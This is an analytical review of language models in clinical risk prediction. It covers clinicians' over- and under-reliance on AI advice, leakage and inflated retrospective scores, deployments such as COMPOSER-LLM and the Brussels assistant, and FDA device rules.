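Neither of the two trials closest to risk prediction included deliberately wrong advice. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with possible heart trouble and answered four questions about triage, risk and treatment. After they consulted GPT-4, scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. No physicians reconsidered their answers without GPT-4, so some of the gain may have come from simply answering a second time. GPT-4 was also given a written description of a subtle abnormality on the heart tracing that the physicians had to spot themselves, although the researchers doubt this mattered.

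On the triage question, only 12% of physicians initially chose the right answer, which was to give aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Most (62%) chose a stress test within two or three days. When the team repeated the prompts in May 2024, after the trial, ChatGPT sometimes recommended that stress test too, so consulting it then could have reinforced the physicians' most common mistake.

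The other trial tested prognosis, using a hypothetical algorithm instead of a language model. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 oncologists to estimate how long three patients with advanced lung cancer would live, then showed them the algorithm's estimate. The share of accurate answers rose by 20.9 percentage points from 54.9%. An answer counted as accurate if it fell within a third of a benchmark based on a published index. The algorithm's ranges were centred on the same benchmark, so an oncologist could score well just by copying its estimate.

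Giving oncologists a patient's life expectancy in months raised accuracy by 27.4 points, while telling them only how the patient compared with their other patients raised it by 2.0, which could be due to chance. Even so, their recommendations hardly changed, with referrals to palliative care rising by 0.7 points and discussions about future care by 1.3.

### Ignoring good advice

The opposite error is to reject or underweight correct advice, which some researchers call automation neglect. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which a model ranked chest X-rays better than 78% of them. Seeing the model's output did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight.

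Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* were even harder to persuade, adopting correct advice in only 10% of the cases where their own answer was wrong. They did keep 86% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. By contrast, the mostly nursing participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. A hospital therefore can't assume whether its staff will rely on AI advice too little or too much.

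More experienced clinicians may be more likely to disregard correct software output. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, software identified every case of a severely narrowed heart valve, while cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6% of them. Their reports changed little when they had the software's help, especially those of the most experienced cardiologists.

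*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial comparing physicians with and without GPT-4, fits this pattern too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 physicians took part and that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. A newer trial using the same diagnostic cases, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), got better results with a version of GPT-4 customised to compare its diagnosis with the clinician's and criticise both. The 70 participants averaged 82% or 85%, depending on whether the clinician or GPT-4 answered first, compared with 75% without AI. Years of experience made no significant difference.

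*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Kenya with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care. GPT-4o reviewed the officers' notes as they wrote them and showed a red alert for serious concerns about diagnosis or treatment. The rate of treatment failure within 14 days did not differ significantly between officers with and without the tool. An audit can show whether the advice or the officers' response to it was at fault.

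Expert physicians then audited 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers had followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officers' decisions unjustified in 716 cases. Most of the problems in this sample therefore arose after the software had given reasonable advice. An audit of red alerts can't show how often the software failed to raise one, so an auditor would also need to sample patients without alerts.

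### Reviewing 290 flags

In the Taiwanese surgery study that used textbook retrieval, 200 of the 290 flags were false and six deaths were missed. To estimate the workload, suppose a reviewer spends two minutes on each flag and wrongly dismisses one true flag in ten.

The review takes 580 minutes, or nearly ten hours. The reviewer wrongly clears nine of the 90 true flags, so missed deaths rise from six to 15 and recall falls from 94% to 84%. If the hospital would accept four false flags for each true one, the reviewer has to clear at least 36 false flags to make up for the nine lost, without counting the time. Clearing 160 of the 200 false flags would leave 121 flags, two thirds of them correct.

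Ten hours is manageable when spread out. At this rate, a hospital with 50 operations a day would get about three flags daily, which would take six minutes to check at two minutes each. But two minutes may not be enough for a proper check. Chanda and colleagues estimated that their 16 questions would take 20 to 30 minutes, or under two minutes each, but those questions were short and the relevant sentences were already highlighted. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who answered before the model did took more than 11 minutes (688 seconds) per case. In Yeh and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's five-turn reports averaged 3,200 tokens, which would take roughly ten minutes to read. At ten minutes per flag, 290 flags would take 48 hours.

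Rushing can make clinicians' mistakes worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without time pressure. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned a right answer, but when it did, the estimates were less accurate under time pressure.

Clinicians who review only flagged patients will also miss the six unflagged patients who died. Reviewing all 4,609 unflagged patients at two minutes each would take about 154 hours, and only one in 768 of them died.

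### Do design changes help?

Links to source passages make false quotations easy to catch, but CORA's results suggest that they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In risk prediction, a link can confirm that the patient's lactate was high, but not that her risk is 43%. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations. Chanda and colleagues propose that software should warn when a search found little and distinguish passages that prove an answer from those that only cover the same subject, but they have not tested either idea.

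Another remedy is to have clinicians record their own estimate before they see the model's. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, cites preliminary evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but it doesn't eliminate it. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave their own estimates first, yet in 560 assessments with AI support they changed 38 right answers after wrong advice and corrected only 29 wrong answers after good advice.

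Everett and colleagues compared clinicians who saw the model's answer before giving their own with clinicians who answered first. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but clinicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial did not include deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether answering first protects clinicians when the model is wrong.

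The model's second opinion was meant to be independent, but clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the prompt. The model's list then included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases. When the model answered first, its list included all three diagnoses given by other clinicians for the same case only 3% of the time. A hospital that wants an independent estimate should therefore keep the clinician's answer out of the prompt. If it also saved both estimates separately, it could count how often the model's advice corrects an error and how often it causes one.

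*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. Systems such as EHR-RAG already collect evidence against a prediction, and cardiovascular clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* wanted something similar. Several suggested showing feature contributions by default, with "what-if" explanations for predictions that seem uncertain. Everett and colleagues' tool displayed disagreements and criticisms, but it was available in both arms, so the trial can't isolate its effect. The model also left out this comparison in 10% of the cases where clinicians answered first.

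Giving doctors less direct advice and leaving more of the reasoning to them does not always improve their decisions. In the sepsis experiment, physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time, compared with 56.3% for those given a plain recommendation.

Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the chest X-ray study, proposes using AI more selectively in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI would handle cases where it is confident and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure. In the X-ray study, the AI helped most when it was confident and the radiologist was not, and its advice did harm when it was uncertain. For risk prediction, this approach would need a language model whose confidence is reliable, and a hospital would first have to confirm that reliability with its own patients.

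## Why can a good retrospective score mislead?

A hospital can cheaply test a model on its own patients' old records because it already knows what happened to those patients. Nearly all the evidence on language models and clinical risk comes from tests like this. But the outcome is already in the file when the test begins, and researchers choose which patients to include, what counts as a correct answer and which score to report. Any of these can make a model look more useful than it would be on a ward.

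### Information from after the prediction time

Leakage can come from a field that looks harmless. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) describes a model that predicts death in intensive care from the first 48 hours of data. When its developers audited their previous version, they found that its inputs included each patient's total length of stay, along with age and sex. Nobody knows the length of a stay until it ends, and in this group patients with longer stays died more often. The developers removed the field and replaced all their earlier results. They also left out diagnosis codes, because MIMIC-IV doesn't record when staff assigned them. A language model would have the same leakage problem if a line in its prompt gave the patient's total length of stay.

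Notes are harder to date correctly because one note can have several timestamps. If a doctor sees our emergency patient at 2 pm but writes the note at 7 pm, an hour after her move to intensive care, the note may mention the move. If the software dates that note 2 pm, a prediction set at 3 pm can use it. *TWICE* (2026), which describes a model that simulates the course of intensive-care patients, dates each note by its service time, which was earlier than the time of writing for 10.15% of notes. Dating every note by when staff first filed it lowered the average AUROC of a conventional comparison model only from 0.8444 to 0.8434. However, that model received each note's type but none of its text, so the result is only weak evidence about language models.

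A retrospective score can mislead even when the notes' timestamps are correct, because notes can reveal what clinicians already plan to do. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out that progress notes often mention discharge plans before the formal discharge, and that filtering by date or deleting obvious discharge words can miss indirect signs of those plans. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) similarly warns about decisions implicit in notes. This information was technically available at prediction time, but a model that reads "home tomorrow if stable" and predicts discharge tomorrow only tells the doctor what she already wrote.

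A model can "predict" death very well at the moment when staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care. *Challenges and recommendations for Electronic Health Records data extraction and preparation* (2025) gives this extreme example and suggests counting contact with palliative care, or a transfer to it, as part of the outcome. The model then has to identify the patient before the family decides, which is harder and more useful.

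Retrieval adds another way for the outcome to leak. The visit most similar to a patient's may well be another of her own. If our patient came back two months later, the search could return that second visit, whose notes would probably mention whether she had needed intensive care the first time. To prevent this, researchers have to divide the records by patient, because dividing them by visit can leave the same person on both sides of the split. The neighbours' outcomes must also have been known at the prediction time. A patient discharged last week, for example, can't yet have a label for death within 90 days. This requirement is difficult to enforce in MIMIC-IV because its curators shifted each patient's dates by a different amount to protect privacy. There seems to be no published case of a clinical retrieval system failing in this way, but the failure can't be ruled out when a paper reports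 only a random split of visits.

### Has the model seen the test before?

A language model's training data may include the test records, or papers about them. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a review of radiology research, raises this concern about any model trained on large amounts of open data. MIMIC is less likely than a public exam to be in the training data, because researchers must sign an agreement to download it. But papers about MIMIC are widely available, and they describe which measurements predicted death in those patients.

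Exposure is easier to establish when the developers did the training themselves, as with MedJev and MIMIC-IV. *TWICE* discloses a milder case, in which checks on simulated patients used the real next 24 hours of some test patients until October 10, 2026. Those checks used no test labels and no published figure comes from them, but the team saw how well its simulations matched part of the test set while it was still developing the model. The Taiwanese surgery team seems to have chosen settings on the patients used for its final score, which has a similar effect.

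Testing on private records is the best protection against a model having seen the test data in training. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* used notes from a San Francisco hospital partly for this reason. Records written after the model's training ended would also work, although a lower score on them could instead mean that patients or care had changed. No one knows how much exposure to MIMIC in training has raised language models' scores on it.

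### When the label is a doctor's decision

The San Francisco team tested two older models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, on samples drawn from 251,401 adult emergency visits. It gave them the first doctor's note from each visit and asked whether the patient should be admitted, have a scan or X-ray, and get antibiotics. The team counted an answer as correct if it matched what staff had done. A resident physician answered the same questions. The table shows GPT-4-turbo's accuracy in a sample of 1,000 visits with the hospital's usual mix of patients. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

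| Question | Patients who had it | GPT-4-turbo, four prompts | Resident | Same answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | 238 | 43% to 58% | 83% | 76% ("no") |
| Scan or X-ray | 630 | 74% | 79% | 63% ("yes") |
| Antibiotics | 172 | 82% to 83% | 78% | 83% ("no") |

The abstract reports that GPT-4-turbo was 8% less accurate than the physician on average. It was 25 percentage points less accurate on whether to admit patients, 4 points less accurate on scans and 5 points more accurate on antibiotics. The antibiotics result shows very little skill, since never prescribing them would have scored the same. On admission, the question closest to risk prediction, GPT-4-turbo did far worse than sending everyone home would have done.

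These scores measure agreement with the hospital's decisions. The resident also disagreed with the hospital on 166 of the 1,000 admission decisions, and the test can't show who was right. Staff may have admitted a patient because of a blood result that arrived later, or because she lived alone. With its most accurate prompt, GPT-4-turbo recommended admission for 417 of the 762 patients who went home. Most of them were probably fine, but the recommendation would count as an error even if the patient had collapsed the next day.

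A high score would be just as ambiguous. A model that predicted every admission correctly would also reproduce the hospital's mistakes, such as sending home too many patients of a certain kind. This is a serious problem if the model is supposed to advise doctors, but not if it is used to forecast how many beds the hospital will need tonight, since that forecast should reflect what the doctors will actually decide.

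Labels based on later events, such as death or a return visit, are closer to what a doctor wants to know, but treatment affects these events, and no choice of label removes this problem entirely. For example, a patient saved by intensive care is recorded as a survivor, and a model trained on enough such cases may learn that similar patients are at low risk.

Newer models have not clearly lost the tendency to over-admit, which GPT-4o also showed in the Turkish study of lung patients.

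### The same model with a different F1

Researchers often test on equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, because a rare outcome would otherwise need a huge sample. Recall and specificity survive this, at least if the researchers draw both groups at random. F1 doesn't. If s is recall, c is specificity and p is the share of patients with the outcome, then

F1 = 2sp / (sp + p + (1 − c)(1 − p)).

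A model with 90% recall and 90% specificity has an F1 of 0.90 when half the patients have the outcome, but 0.26 when 2% do. Out of 1,000 patients at the lower rate, it identifies 18 of the 20 who have the outcome and raises 98 false alarms.

The San Francisco team drew both kinds of sample, so its counts show the effect in real patients. These are the F1 scores for admission, again with GPT-4-turbo's most accurate prompt.

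| Sample | Share admitted | GPT-4-turbo | Resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 200 visits | 50% | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Usual mix, 1,000 visits | 24% | 0.52 | 0.65 |

GPT-4-turbo looks slightly better than the resident in the first row and much worse in the second, although its recall and specificity hardly changed. The resident was more selective in the second sample, with specificity rising from 74% to 90%, but would have outscored the model there even without that change.

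### The 0.86 for death after surgery

One of the most quoted results in this field comes from a balanced sample. In *Large Language Model Capabilities in Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prognostication*, Chung, Fong and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on patients at three Seattle hospitals. They gave the model a description of the operation and either up to ten notes written before it or a summary of those notes, and asked it questions such as whether the patient would die in hospital. Its best F1 score for predicting death in hospital was 0.86, with 10 or 20 solved examples in the prompt.

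Chung and colleagues drew their samples from 137,535 operations with a death rate of 0.3%, but half of the sampled patients had died. They report both figures and call for large prospective tests before anyone relies on the results.

Estimating F1 at the real death rate requires recall and specificity, which the study's supplement appears to list in the wrong columns. For the prompt with the original notes and no examples, it lists a recall of 0.99, a specificity of 0.66 and a precision of 0.51. In a sample where half the patients died, that recall and specificity would give a precision of 0.74, not 0.51. The figures are consistent if recall was about 0.50 and specificity 0.99. On the same reading, the prompt with 20 examples had a recall of about 0.79 and a specificity of 0.94. The published F1 scores also match accuracy, so they are probably micro-F1. The table therefore gives F1 recalculated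 for death alone.

| Prompt | Published score | F1 for death, balanced sample | Deaths caught per 10,000 operations (of 30) | False alarms | F1 for death, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.74 | 0.66 | 15 | 100 | 0.21 |
| 20 examples | 0.86 | 0.85 | 24 | 598 | 0.07 |

At the real death rate, the score of 0.86 falls to about 0.07, or to 0.03 if the supplement's columns are correct as printed. The ranking of the two prompts also reverses. Adding examples to the prompt catches nine more deaths but raises about 500 more false alarms, or roughly 55 for each extra death caught. One likely reason is that the team balanced the examples too, so about half of the patients in them had died. Zhan and colleagues later found that showing a model more deaths makes it more likely to predict death. Because the specificity of 0.99 is rounded, the prompt without examples could raise anywhere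 from 50 to 150 false alarms rather than exactly 100, but that is still far below the 598 with examples.

Later papers have repeated the score without mentioning that half the patients in the sample had died. Stamm and colleagues call the 0.86 "acceptable" in their review and compare it with random guessing. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine*, repeat it without describing the sample. Stamm and colleagues also report an F1 of 32.2% for GPT-4 in a different study, on predicting death within 30 days of leaving hospital. That was the best result in the study, ahead of 28.9% for the best trained model. It looks far worse than 0.86, but the two studies' scores can't be compared without the death rates in both.

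GPT-4 Turbo's result is also outdated. Newer studies more often report AUROC, which a balanced sample doesn't inflate in this way. Measured by AUROC, GPT-5.1 was fairly good at ranking intensive-care patients by their risk of dying in hospital.

### A higher AUROC can be less useful

AUROC is also limited because it averages over every possible threshold, while a hospital uses only one. Net benefit measures a model's value at the threshold where the hospital would act, by counting correct flags and subtracting a penalty for false ones. At a threshold of 20%, each false flag subtracts a quarter of what a correct flag adds.

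Suppose two well-calibrated models predict risk for 1,000 hypothetical patients, 100 of whom will have the outcome. Model C assigns a 30% risk to 200 patients, 12% to 300, and just under 1% to the other 500. Model D assigns 75% to 60 patients and about 6% to everyone else.

| At a threshold of 20% | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Correct flags | 60 | 45 |
| False flags | 140 | 15 |
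| Net benefit | 0.025 | 0.041 |

Model C is much better than model D at recognising patients who are safe, which raises its AUROC but doesn't help a hospital that only acts when predicted risk is above 20%. Model D is more useful to that hospital because it finds a small group of patients, three quarters of whom will have the outcome. At a threshold of 5%, model C moves ahead, with 0.075 against 0.053 for model D, because a hospital that acts on small risks needs to know which patients need no action.

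Net benefit can also compare yes-or-no decisions. In the San Francisco sample with the usual mix of patients, GPT-4-turbo identified 81 more of the admitted patients than the resident did, but it also wrongly recommended 338 more admissions, about four for each additional patient identified. Its recommendations are therefore better only if the hospital would admit people with a risk below about 19%. This comparison assumes the hospital's admission decisions were correct, which has all the problems described above.

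Few published studies of language models seem to report net benefit. One that does, described in the review by Shi and colleagues, compared Qwen-2 and Llama-3 with SWEDEHEART-AI, a small neural network, at predicting death within a year of a heart attack. The neural network had both the higher AUROC and the higher net benefit across thresholds, so either measure would have identified it as the better model.

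### Another hospital, another year

SWEDEHEART-AI was trained on a Swedish registry and tested on patients from MIMIC-IV in Boston. Trained models can evidently perform well far from where they were developed, but Shin and Kim's system lost 0.09 in AUROC between Boston and Stanford. In a study of kidney injury after surgery, which Shi and colleagues also summarise, frameworks built on language models kept their performance better than XGBoost and random forest on patients from another country. This is some evidence that general medical knowledge transfers more easily than patterns learned at one hospital.

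Some scores, such as F1, depend on how common a condition is as well as on how well the model detects it. RespBERT, which detects a severe lung condition from radiology reports, had an F1 of 74.5% at one hospital and 64.2% at another. The model may have worked less well at the second hospital, or the condition may have been rarer there.

Calibration can fail even when the ranking holds. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 20% risk of transfer to intensive care, and the hospital then loses some of its intensive care beds, which halves every patient's odds of transfer. The group's true risk falls to 11%, but the model still predicts 20% because the patients' vital signs have not changed.

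Records also change over time, for instance as doctors copy more text into their notes, and many of these tests use records from 2019 or earlier. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, warn that performance can shift between sites and over time at one site. They expect these shifts to be less predictable for language models than for older kinds of model, because performance depends so much on how people use them. A hospital should therefore test a model on its most recent patients and keep testing it.

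### What researchers are supposed to report

TRIPOD-LLM extends an established guideline for reporting prediction models. It has 19 main items and 50 sub-items, of which 14 and 32 apply to every study. Several of them would help a reader spot the problems described here:

| Problem | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| Training exposure | The model's version and last training date, and the dates of the oldest and newest text used in development and testing |
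| Balanced samples | How they handled imbalanced data, and how many patients had the outcome in each analysis |
| Convenient thresholds | How they obtained probabilities and chose the cutoff |
| Tuning on test patients | Which data they used to develop the prompts |
| Change of site | How patients in the development and test data differed, if known |

Gallifant and colleagues stress that the checklist covers only reporting. It isn't a guide to running a test or a tool for judging quality, so a study could report every item and still have a leak. The main checklist doesn't mention calibration or net benefit, so a study can comply without reporting them. Full reporting also doesn't help if readers ignore it, as happened with the 50:50 sample in Seattle.

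Reviews in neighbouring fields suggest that many studies don't report basic details of their methods. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline to studies of kidney medicine and found that they often omitted details of the prompts and seldom shared code. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies of chatbots for patients. None published its full prompts, and only one referred to the guideline.

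Shi and colleagues reviewed 41 critical care studies, covering education and paperwork as well as prediction. They judged most to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect, usually the analysis, where common faults included missing calibration, weak validation and possible leakage. They don't state in the main text how many studies reported calibration or tested their model at a second hospital. They count 39 of the 41 studies as retrospective, although their table labels three as prospective.

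## What has been shown in working hospitals, and what rules apply?

A model that scores well on old records still has to work when notes are unfinished, results are late and staff may ignore it. Hospitals can test this in stages.

| Stage | What the hospital does | What it can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The model makes predictions from live data, but nobody treating the patients sees them | Whether data arrive in time, how often the model would raise an alert, and how accurate it is |
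| Supervised pilot | A few clinicians see the predictions while a project team checks them | How long review takes, and whether staff understand and follow the predictions |
| Trial with patient outcomes | Some patients or wards get the tool and others don't, preferably at random | Whether patients do better |
| Routine use with monitoring | Everyone uses the tool while the hospital keeps checking it | Whether it still works after patients, staff or software change |

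At least one risk predictor that uses retrieval has reached silent running, in which a model runs on live patient data but clinicians don't see its predictions. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*.

### A sepsis alert that reads the notes

COMPOSER-LLM predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It adds a language model to COMPOSER, a neural network that the University of California San Diego had trained on vital signs, laboratory results and other coded data.

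1. Every hour, COMPOSER gives each emergency patient a score for the risk of sepsis within four hours. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert, and a score below 0.5 does not.
2. For scores in between, the software searches the patient's notes for about 50 signs, such as fever or low blood pressure. It retrieves five chunks of text for each sign.
3. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from 2023, reads the chunks and answers whether the sign is present. It does this three times, and the majority answer counts.
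4. A calculator ranks severe sepsis and 18 conditions that can resemble it or occur with it.
5. The software sends an alert if severe sepsis is in the top five and the language model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

The calculator uses Bayes' rule. For a condition D and signs S₁ to S_M,

P(D | S₁, …, S_M) = P(D) × P(S₁ | D) × … × P(S_M | D) / P(S₁, …, S_M).

Suppose sepsis and heart failure are equally common, fever occurs in 80% of sepsis patients and 20% of heart failure patients, and high lactate occurs in 60% and 30%. Multiplying these rates makes a patient with both signs eight times as likely to have sepsis as heart failure (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 against 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). This calculation treats the signs as independent, so it can count overlapping evidence twice.

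This system uses the language model only to find facts. When Shashikumar and colleagues instead asked it directly whether patients with intermediate scores had sepsis, the system's recall in the retrospective test was 34%, compared with 72% for the full method.

The silent run covered 754 visits to two emergency departments between May 1 and June 15, 2024. Sepsis developed in 139 of them.

| Version | Recall | Precision | False alarms per 1,000 patient-hours |
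|---|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER alone | 70.8% | 25.1% | 34 |
| With a sepsis score from the notes | 70.5% | 36.3% | 20 |
| With the ranked list of conditions | 70.8% | 58.2% | 8.6 |

These percentages imply about 290 false alarms for COMPOSER alone and 70 for the version with the ranked list, but the scoring favors the version with the list. An alert counted as correct if the patient had sepsis and severe sepsis was anywhere in the top five, but it counted as false only if the patient didn't have sepsis and severe sepsis ranked first. A nurse would get an alert whenever severe sepsis was in the top five, whether or not the patient had it. If half of the 220 false alarms that disappeared were alerts with severe sepsis ranked second to fifth, precision would be about 35% rather than 58%.

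The middle version doesn't rank conditions, so this rule can't have helped it. It cut false alarms from about 290 to 170 with almost no loss of recall, which is better evidence that reading the notes helped. Reported recall is probably too high for all three versions, because the test included only patients whose COMPOSER score passed 0.5 at some point. Patients who developed sepsis without passing that score weren't counted as missed.

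Two physicians from the research team also reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. The abstract reports this as 62% having bacterial infections, a stronger claim. The result is also partly due to the system's design, since alerts for intermediate scores require the language model to find a suspected bacterial infection. If a doctor had already recorded that suspicion, the alert may have added little new information.

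In the silent run, the system performed about as well on live notes, some of them possibly unfinished, as it had on old ones. The run couldn't show any benefit to patients, because no nurse saw the alerts. Shashikumar and colleagues report that COMPOSER's earlier rollout at these hospitals was associated with a 17% relative fall in sepsis deaths, but that rollout was a quality improvement programme and didn't include the language model.

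A trial to confirm an effect of that size would have to be large. About 8.5% of the sepsis patients in the study died in hospital. A trial would need about 5,400 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 7.1%. These two departments would take nearly ten years to supply them at the rate of the silent run. A realistic trial would need many hospitals, or a more common outcome such as the time to the first antibiotic.

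Some randomised trials of language models have measured patient outcomes, including one in Kenyan primary care, but the tool tested there did not estimate risk.

### The Brussels assistant

Hospitals have made more progress with assistants that find and summarise information than with risk prediction. Their use shows that retrieval can run inside a hospital's systems, but it doesn't test whether retrieval can help predict patient outcomes.

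The largest deployment covered here is at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc in Brussels, which Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) describe in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*. The assistant runs Qwen3-235B on the hospital's own server and opens inside the record system. Every prompt includes the patient's allergies, conditions and drugs, each with the date when staff recorded it, so that the model can allow for old entries being out of date. The software also adds up to 20 of the hospital's documents, limited to 50,000 characters in total. That is very roughly 12,000 tokens, far less than the 74,000 or more in the records of the average hospital stay that Myers and colleagues tested.

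Twenty-eight senior physicians tried the tool for a month. Eighteen used it daily, and five gave up after first exploring it. The hospital then opened it to physicians, nurses and students, and between May 8 and October 13, 2025, 1,028 people had 14,910 conversations with it. A little over half of these users used it at least weekly.

| First request in the conversation | Pilot (482 conversations) | Hospital-wide (14,910) |
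|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 29.2% | 36.8% |
| Summarising | 29.5% | 26.5% |
| Drafting notes | 15.1% | 20.7% |
| Diagnosis or decision support | 25.1% | 11.0% |
| Other | 1.0% | 5.0% |

The system came closest to risk prediction when geriatricians used it to collect the items for HEMORR2HAGES, a bleeding risk score. It found the right data but misread parts of the score, including an item that the reviewing physician said should refer to active bleeding. The physician still agreed with its conclusion that the patient needed a blood thinner and close monitoring.

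Griot and colleagues did not measure time saved or patient outcomes, and they relied on voluntary feedback for information on errors. Physicians rated 5.8% of replies in the pilot. After the wider launch, staff left 190 ratings for 20,225 messages, or under 1%. If one reply in 100 contained a dangerous error, there would be about 200 such errors, and at this rate staff would report about two of them. Staff may report serious errors more often, but only if they notice them.

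A hospital that counts only the ratings can record an error as a success. One physician gave a thumbs-up but then commented that the assistant had wrongly described an eye operation.

### Two Japanese evaluations

In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4.1 to patient data at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo. The software copied the records into a separate database every 24 hours. A prediction made at triage from such a copy could miss everything that had happened since the patient arrived.

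GPT-4.1 selected from a set of fixed queries, such as one for laboratory results between two dates, rather than searching by similarity. The team tested it on past records of eight patients treated for a resistant bloodstream infection, with six tasks and ten runs of each.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Latest body weight | Correct in every run |
| Antibiotics at a given date | Correct in every run |
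| White cell count nearest a given date | One patient wrong in five of ten runs |
| Blood cultures over two months | Species correct, but one patient's list included samples that weren't blood |
| Kidney function, calculated from several values | Correct for all but one patient |
| Days of vancomycin after cultures turned negative | Some patients wrong in all ten runs |

GPT-4.1 always picked the right query, but it sometimes used the wrong dates or misread the results. For some patients in the last row, running the prompt again would have produced the same wrong answer. In another case the antibiotic data were unavailable, and GPT-4.1 reported two drugs that appeared only as examples in its prompt. A risk predictor that did this would base its estimate on a treatment the patient may never have had.

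The newer study, *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026), describes an assistant at Hokkaido University Hospital. The assistant runs Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, and has been on the hospital's internal network since September 14, 2026. It isn't yet connected to patient records, so staff have to export data and attach it.

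Before that move, the team asked 180 questions about documents such as hospital manuals, guidelines and the medical fee schedule. The model answered 81.3% correctly when one keyword search supplied ten passages, and 97.2% when it could search, open files and run code. On questions that required filtering or counting, it answered 16.7% correctly with the single search and 87.8% with the other method. Even when the ten passages included all the evidence for such a question, the model got only 12 of 32 answers right.

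The team wrote the questions itself and compared its system with an untuned search, so the overall gap may be smaller elsewhere. The counting result is still relevant to prediction. For example, finding out how many times our emergency patient was in hospital last year requires counting, and the ten best passages from a search may not contain the answer.

### When is a risk predictor a medical device in the United States?

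The answer depends mainly on what the software is for, not on whether it contains a language model. Federal law excludes decision support software from the definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets in guidance issued on January 29, 2026:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sources such as heart monitors.
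2. It works with medical information, such as the patient's record or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

A risk score usually fails the third criterion because the FDA treats it as a specific output rather than a set of options. According to the National Law Review, the agency already treated disease-specific scores this way in its 2022 guidance. Under an exception in the new guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The examples in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) show how the FDA applies these rules.

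| Software | FDA position |
|---|---|
| Alarm for sepsis or stroke | Device |
| Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No enforcement for now |
| Hospitalization for heart failure, predicted from data such as daily heart rate | Device |
| Death in hospital, predicted from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation | Device |
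| Death within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, for planning | No enforcement for now |
| Matching a patient's record to guidelines | Not a device, if it meets the fourth criterion |

Faruq and Deoras (2026), who work at the FDA, write in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the 24-hour cardiovascular score fails the fourth criterion. The agency reasons that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to check what the score is based on, and that time pressure increases automation bias.

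By the same logic, software that predicts whether our emergency patient will need intensive care within 24 hours would very probably count as a device. COMPOSER-LLM directly matches the sepsis example. Software that forecasts how many beds the hospital will need tonight might fall under a separate exclusion for administrative software.

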